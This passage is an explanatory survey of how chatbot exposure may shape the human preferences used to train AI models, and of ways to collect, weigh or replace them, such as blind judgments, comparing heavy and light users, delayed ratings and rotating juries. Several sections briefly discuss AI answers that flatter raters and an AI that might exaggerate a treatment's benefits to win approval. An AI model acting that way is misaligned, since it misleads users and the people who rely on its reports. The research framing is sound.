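The argument is strongest when votes are meant to be evidence about facts, such as which answer people find easier to follow. A vote is weaker evidence to the extent that the person would have cast it whether or not the answer was better. An annotator who just copies a suggested rating adds no evidence to it, but one who has learned to notice real faults gives better evidence than before. When the developer only wants to know what users like, shaping is a problem mainly if the annotators have read much more machine text than the users have.

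A panel with a real mandate doesn't lose it just because chatbots have shaped its members' tastes. The case of the ruler shows an exception. Suppose the panel has to decide how much power an AI company should have, and its members learned about the subject mainly from that company's chatbot. Their approval would do little to justify the company's power, and even less if the company had set out to win them over.

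If a company serves a user's preferences for the sake of his well-being, it often still has a reason to give him what he wants after a model has shaped those preferences. The podcaster needs his script, just as the doctor's victims need their beds. But his need gives the company no reason to design its next model so that more people come to depend on complete scripts. If he would rather be able to write again, the company also has a reason to help him need complete scripts less.

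## Ways to collect and weigh preferences that may have been shaped

A developer who suspects that chatbots have shaped people's preferences can collect or weigh those preferences differently, or train on something else. Each method works against only some kinds of shaping.

### Judging before seeing a suggestion

The easiest precaution is to record an annotator's judgment before showing her any model's opinion. In *WhoSaidIt*, Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) did this at the language-learning company Duolingo. Their annotators read short sentences in 11 languages and marked what each one revealed about the speaker, such as whether the speaker was a parent or a vegetarian. The researchers cite the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues as a reason for collecting independent judgments first.

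Models still influenced the work in other ways. The researchers had used GPT-4o to help find patterns in sample sentences, which human experts turned into guidelines. For relabeling, they chose about two sentences where a model disagreed with the old label for every one where it agreed. In English and Chinese, the new labels for a speaker's gender matched the old ones little better than chance. That doesn't show that GPT-4o caused the changes. But if a model helps define the categories, hiding its suggestions removes only part of its influence.

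Recording people's judgments before showing them a suggestion also lets a developer measure how much the suggestion changes their answers. In an experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people decided whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer and could change their own. They changed about 33% of their answers when the AI disagreed and 0.3% when it agreed. A developer could keep both answers, using the first as an independent opinion and comparing it with the second to see how much annotators defer to the AI.

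This adds a step for every item. People's own judgments also became more biased as they interacted with the AI, so it would be safer to collect a whole batch of independent judgments before revealing any of the model's answers.

### Putting human writing back in

Adding answers by human writers gives annotators a wider choice, and they may well prefer those answers. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025), fewer than half of participants chose the model's reply in 20 of 23 turns, though the share who did so ranged from 5% to 68% across turns.

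Other comparisons favor the model. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) reports that raters tended to prefer scientific texts that a model had improved, especially for clarity and excitement. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, people who had written a paragraph about their political views preferred the AI's version in 63% of cases. In just over half of those cases, they chose it because it reflected their opinion better.

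So people don't always prefer human answers when they are available, and a fair test needs good ones. Including them would reveal preferences that don't show up in a choice between two model answers, but it wouldn't show where those preferences came from.

Hiring good writers to produce answers is expensive, and comparisons with text unlike the model's own are less useful for training. A developer might therefore include human answers in only a small share of comparisons, to check whether annotators still recognize good writing that differs from the model's.

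### Comparing heavy and light users

Asking annotators how often they use chatbots takes little effort. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), a study of exercise-coaching chatbots, reports ten participants' answers to this question. Eight used chatbots at least a few times a week, one a few times a month, and one never. The two who used them least also had the lowest opinion of generative AI. Ten people are far too few to generalize from, but their answers illustrate why light users may differ from heavy users in their attitudes toward AI as well as their exposure to it.

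In an invented example, a developer asks 200 heavy users and 200 light users to choose between the two answers about sleep. The bulleted answer gets 75% of the heavy users' votes and 62% of the light users'. After a month without chatbots, 68% of the heavy users choose it. The table also shows what would happen if the developer trained on each result, using the same simplified training as in the first sleep example.

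| Judges | Prefer the list | Reward gap | Lists in the trained chatbot's answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heavy users | 75% | 1.10 | 99% |
| Heavy users after a month without chatbots | 68% | 0.75 | 95% |
| Light users | 62% | 0.49 | 88% |

With groups of this size, the 13-point gap between heavy and light users has a margin of error of about nine points, so it is probably real. But exposure may not have caused it. People who already liked lists may use chatbots more because chatbots supply them, or heavy users may have jobs that require a lot of skimming.

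The seven-point fall, meaning 14 fewer people chose the list, is better evidence because it compares the same people at two times. How strong this evidence is depends on how often people change their answers anyway. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days and favored the same answer in only 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% when they had first called an answer "much" better and 59% when they had called it "slightly" better.

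If the heavy users were equally changeable, 64 of the 200 would switch, 39 away from the list and 25 to it. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten. If only 20 people had switched, 17 of them away from the list, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. So the developer needs to know how many people moved in each direction, as well as the two percentages.

Something else might also have changed during the month, so the developer could randomly assign some heavy users to keep using chatbots and test them at the same times. If this group's support for the list fell from 75% to 73%, the best estimate of the effect of giving up chatbots would be five points instead of seven. Such a trial would be expensive, and it could recruit only people willing to give up chatbots for a month, who may be the least attached to them.

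If the seven points hold up, they would show that some of the heavy users' support depended on recent use. The remaining six-point gap between heavy and light users might come from tastes the heavy users had before they used chatbots, or from effects that take longer than a month to fade. The light users' 62% isn't free of chatbot influence, because they read chatbot answers too.

The fall also wouldn't prove that the lost preference was a mistake. Someone who reads forty chatbot answers a day has a good reason to want lists she can skim, and she doesn't have that reason during a month off. By Elster's reversal test, her preference would still look more like adaptation than learning, because it disappeared when her circumstances changed back.

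Data on chatbot use help even if nobody knows why heavy and light users' preferences differ. Suppose that 90% of annotators are heavy users, but only half the public are. Support for lists is 74% in the annotators' votes but 68.5% among the public. If heavy users among the annotators have the same tastes as heavy users elsewhere, the developer can correct the estimate by weighting heavy and light users according to their shares of the public.

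### Asking again later

Asking again after a delay helps with influences that wear off quickly, such as a suggested rating or a flattering answer. It also reveals ratings that don't reflect a settled opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues found an annotator who rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a chatbot's routine greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They argue that repeating even a small set of questions would be informative, though they don't know whether filtering out inconsistent answers would improve reward models.

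Asking people after they have lived with the result is more informative. Liang and colleagues had 200 people use a chatbot to choose products with a required feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. They rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 after deciding what to buy, and again after learning whether their choice met the requirement. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings scored 3.74 at first and 2.65 afterwards. One trained on ratings given after a simulated outcome scored 3.69 and 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers would return the product, was 64% for the first chatbot and 23% for the second.

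The purchases were imaginary, but the method suits much of the advice people ask chatbots for. Two weeks after a chatbot gives the sleep advice, the company could ask users whether they tried any of it and whether they are sleeping better. Many users wouldn't reply, and many other things affect sleep, so the company would have to ask a lot of people.

Liang and colleagues avoid the wait by having a model simulate what happens next. They argue that the simulation doesn't have to be accurate, as long as it doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the user, because the chatbot then gains nothing by raising false hopes. But an annotator who reads a simulated outcome is still reading another model's output, and outcomes can't show which of two equally effective answers is more pleasant to read.

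### Telling people where a preference may have come from

Colburn's and Bruckner's work suggests countering covert influence by telling an annotator that reading chatbot output may have given her a taste for lists, then asking whether she stands by her vote. The evidence so far is discouraging. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* found that warnings didn't reduce the effect of slanted AI suggestions.

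Warnings also failed in a follow-up experiment with 669 writers in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*. Some of the writers had to acknowledge a message about AI's effects, such as its tendency to make people's political opinions seem more extreme. The messages did not reliably change how often writers edited the AI's text or preferred it to their own. Yet writers in the main study had rated the acceptability of seeming more extreme at only 35 out of 100, compared with 81 for seeming clearer.

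Perhaps they endorsed the text despite its faults because they thought the greater clarity was worth it. Or perhaps a general warning didn't tell them what the AI had done to their own paragraph. A developer could give an annotator more specific information, such as how often she had chosen a list whose headings added nothing.

Even then, her explanation might be unreliable. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between pairs of chatbot answers and explain their choices. On a fifth of the trials, the explanation page showed the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps. One had picked an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus, then praised the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

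The experiment shows that people can sincerely give reasons that played no part in their choice. Many of these choices were probably close calls, though, and someone who loves lists might notice if a list had been replaced with a paragraph. Telling annotators about an influence could also create a new bias if they start voting against lists to prove their independence.

### Writing down principles and reasons

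A developer can also train on written principles. A principle such as "use a list only when the reader has steps to follow" keeps the same wording no matter how many chatbot answers annotators read. People can read it and object to it, which they can't do with a reward model's millions of numbers. But the people who write the principles have read model outputs too, and their idea of a clear answer may have changed along with the annotators'.

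Principles also need interpretation. Edelman and colleagues imagine an AI whose principles tell it to be helpful, and a student who asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The AI could give the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas, and any of these could count as helpful. If a model interprets the principles, it may reintroduce the habits they were meant to control. If developers draw the principles from long conversations between people and AI, they can't easily separate what people wanted from AI suggestions that people merely accepted.

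Edelman and colleagues call their richer descriptions of people's values *thick models of value*. In one existing method, a language model interviews people about hard cases, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. The interviews are used to identify what people would pay attention to when choosing well, such as whether an answer is compassionate. "Pro-life" and "pro-choice" don't count as values in this method.

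A record can also include the reasons why one value improves on another, to separate a considered change of mind from drift. For example, respect for the listener might explain when honesty should come first and when tact should come first.

An interview with an annotator might reveal that she likes lists because they help a tired reader find the next step. The developer could then check that reason against her votes. If she also prefers lists that make the next step harder to find, something else must be influencing her. But interviews take much longer than clicks, and a model that conducts them may suggest to annotators the reasons it then records.

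### Ideals in place of observed preferences

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, reject aggregate preferences as the target for training AI. They argue that people want accurate and honest AI but often reward answers that agree with them, so developers should train for what people aspire to. Kazeev and Phan want AI to be competent at solving users' problems, within limits set by accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Developers would test for these qualities using measures other than approval, such as whether medical advice improved patients' health.

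Judging an AI by results such as blood tests would help against flattery, which can sway a human rater but doesn't change a test result. Kazeev and Phan also warn that an AI judged this way might learn to exaggerate a treatment's benefits so that more patients take it. They therefore require the AI to be honest even when a lie would help.

Kazeev and Phan say little about bullet points. They would let AI adapt its style to its users and follow people's values on questions such as growth versus conservation, where no outside test proves one side right. Even where results can be measured, somebody has to decide which results matter. They say the user's goal determines which ones do, but a chatbot may have shaped that goal. The podcaster now wants a finished script by Thursday, and an AI that provides one is competent by that measure, even if he originally wanted to become a writer.

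They also answer the objection that their standards are a product of Western culture. They accept that choosing such standards is part of a tradition, but argue that accuracy can be checked against reality in a way that views about gender roles can't. This defends accuracy well but helps less with deciding what people aspire to.

### The risk of freezing old tastes

A developer could try to avoid the influence of chatbots by using preference data from before 2022 or by consulting only people who rarely use chatbots. Taken to its extreme, this approach leads to *static alignment*, which ties a model to what people wanted at a particular time, whereas *dynamic alignment* updates the model as people's wants change.

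Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, illustrates the danger of the static approach by imagining that the Dartmouth summer project of 1956, an early attempt to create AI, had succeeded, and that the world still relied on an AI with the values of that time. We would find many of those values repressive, and such wide use of the AI would make them harder to leave behind.

Old tastes are less objectionable than old moral views, but they can still be badly informed. For example, a developer who followed the programmer's old votes would leave out the tests. People who avoid chatbots today are also a poor sample of the public.

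Old preference data are more useful for comparison with new judgments of the same pairs. If the two differ, the developer can look for the reason before deciding which to follow.

### A jury that changes with the public

Freedman proposes a way to keep up with changing values without repeating the whole training process. The developer starts with a large set of comparisons made by many people and learns a few basic reward functions that capture how their preferences differ. For example, one might reward structure and another warmth. Each person's reward model is a weighted sum of these functions, so structure can have a very different weight for one person than for another.

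After the chatbot writes several possible answers, a jury of these personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. The developer regularly recruits new people, works out their weights from a few comparisons, and adds their models to the jury. The basic functions stay the same, so these updates take few resources. The developer removes each model after a fixed number of rounds.

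Freedman tested the voting with simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, using weights set by hand and answers written by Claude Opus 5. Juries from different centuries usually chose different answers. On a question about gender equality, a jury drawn equally from all three centuries most often chose the 16th-century jury's favorite under Freedman's main voting rule. Under two of the three other rules, it most often chose the 20th-century jury's favorite. The example is artificial, but it shows why old jurors have to leave and how much the voting rule can affect the result.

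Freedman also proves a limit on how far the jury's values can be from the public's. The distance is at most the error in estimating jurors' weights, plus the error from using a limited number of jurors, plus

(ω - 1)δ/2

where ω is the number of rounds that jurors serve and δ is the most that the public's values can move in one round. If support for lists rises by one point a month and jurors serve for 12 months, the jury lags behind the public by 5.5 points. Shorter terms reduce the lag, but they also leave fewer jurors at any one time, so chance matters more.

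This method can't distinguish growth from shaping, because it measures how closely the jury matches what people value now, regardless of why they value it. Freedman's model is "intentionally agnostic" about whether the public's values change because individuals change their minds or because different people join the population, and it leaves out the reasons for either. If a recommender system turned half the public into conspiracy theorists, a jury that changed to match would count as accurate, just as it would if half the public had learned something true.

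It could also miss a new taste. If nobody in the original data had seen emoji in headings, the basic reward functions might have no way to represent a preference about them. Recruiting new jurors wouldn't help, because the developer could describe their tastes only with the old functions.

But because each juror has a separate vote, a developer who also recorded jurors' chatbot use could rerun the election with only the light users, or with only the jurors whose preferences hadn't changed after a month without chatbots. If the same answer won every time, it wouldn't matter for that decision whether chatbots had shaped the jurors' preferences. If the winner changed, the developer would know where to spend money on slower evidence, such as interviews about people's reasons or a check on whether they slept better.
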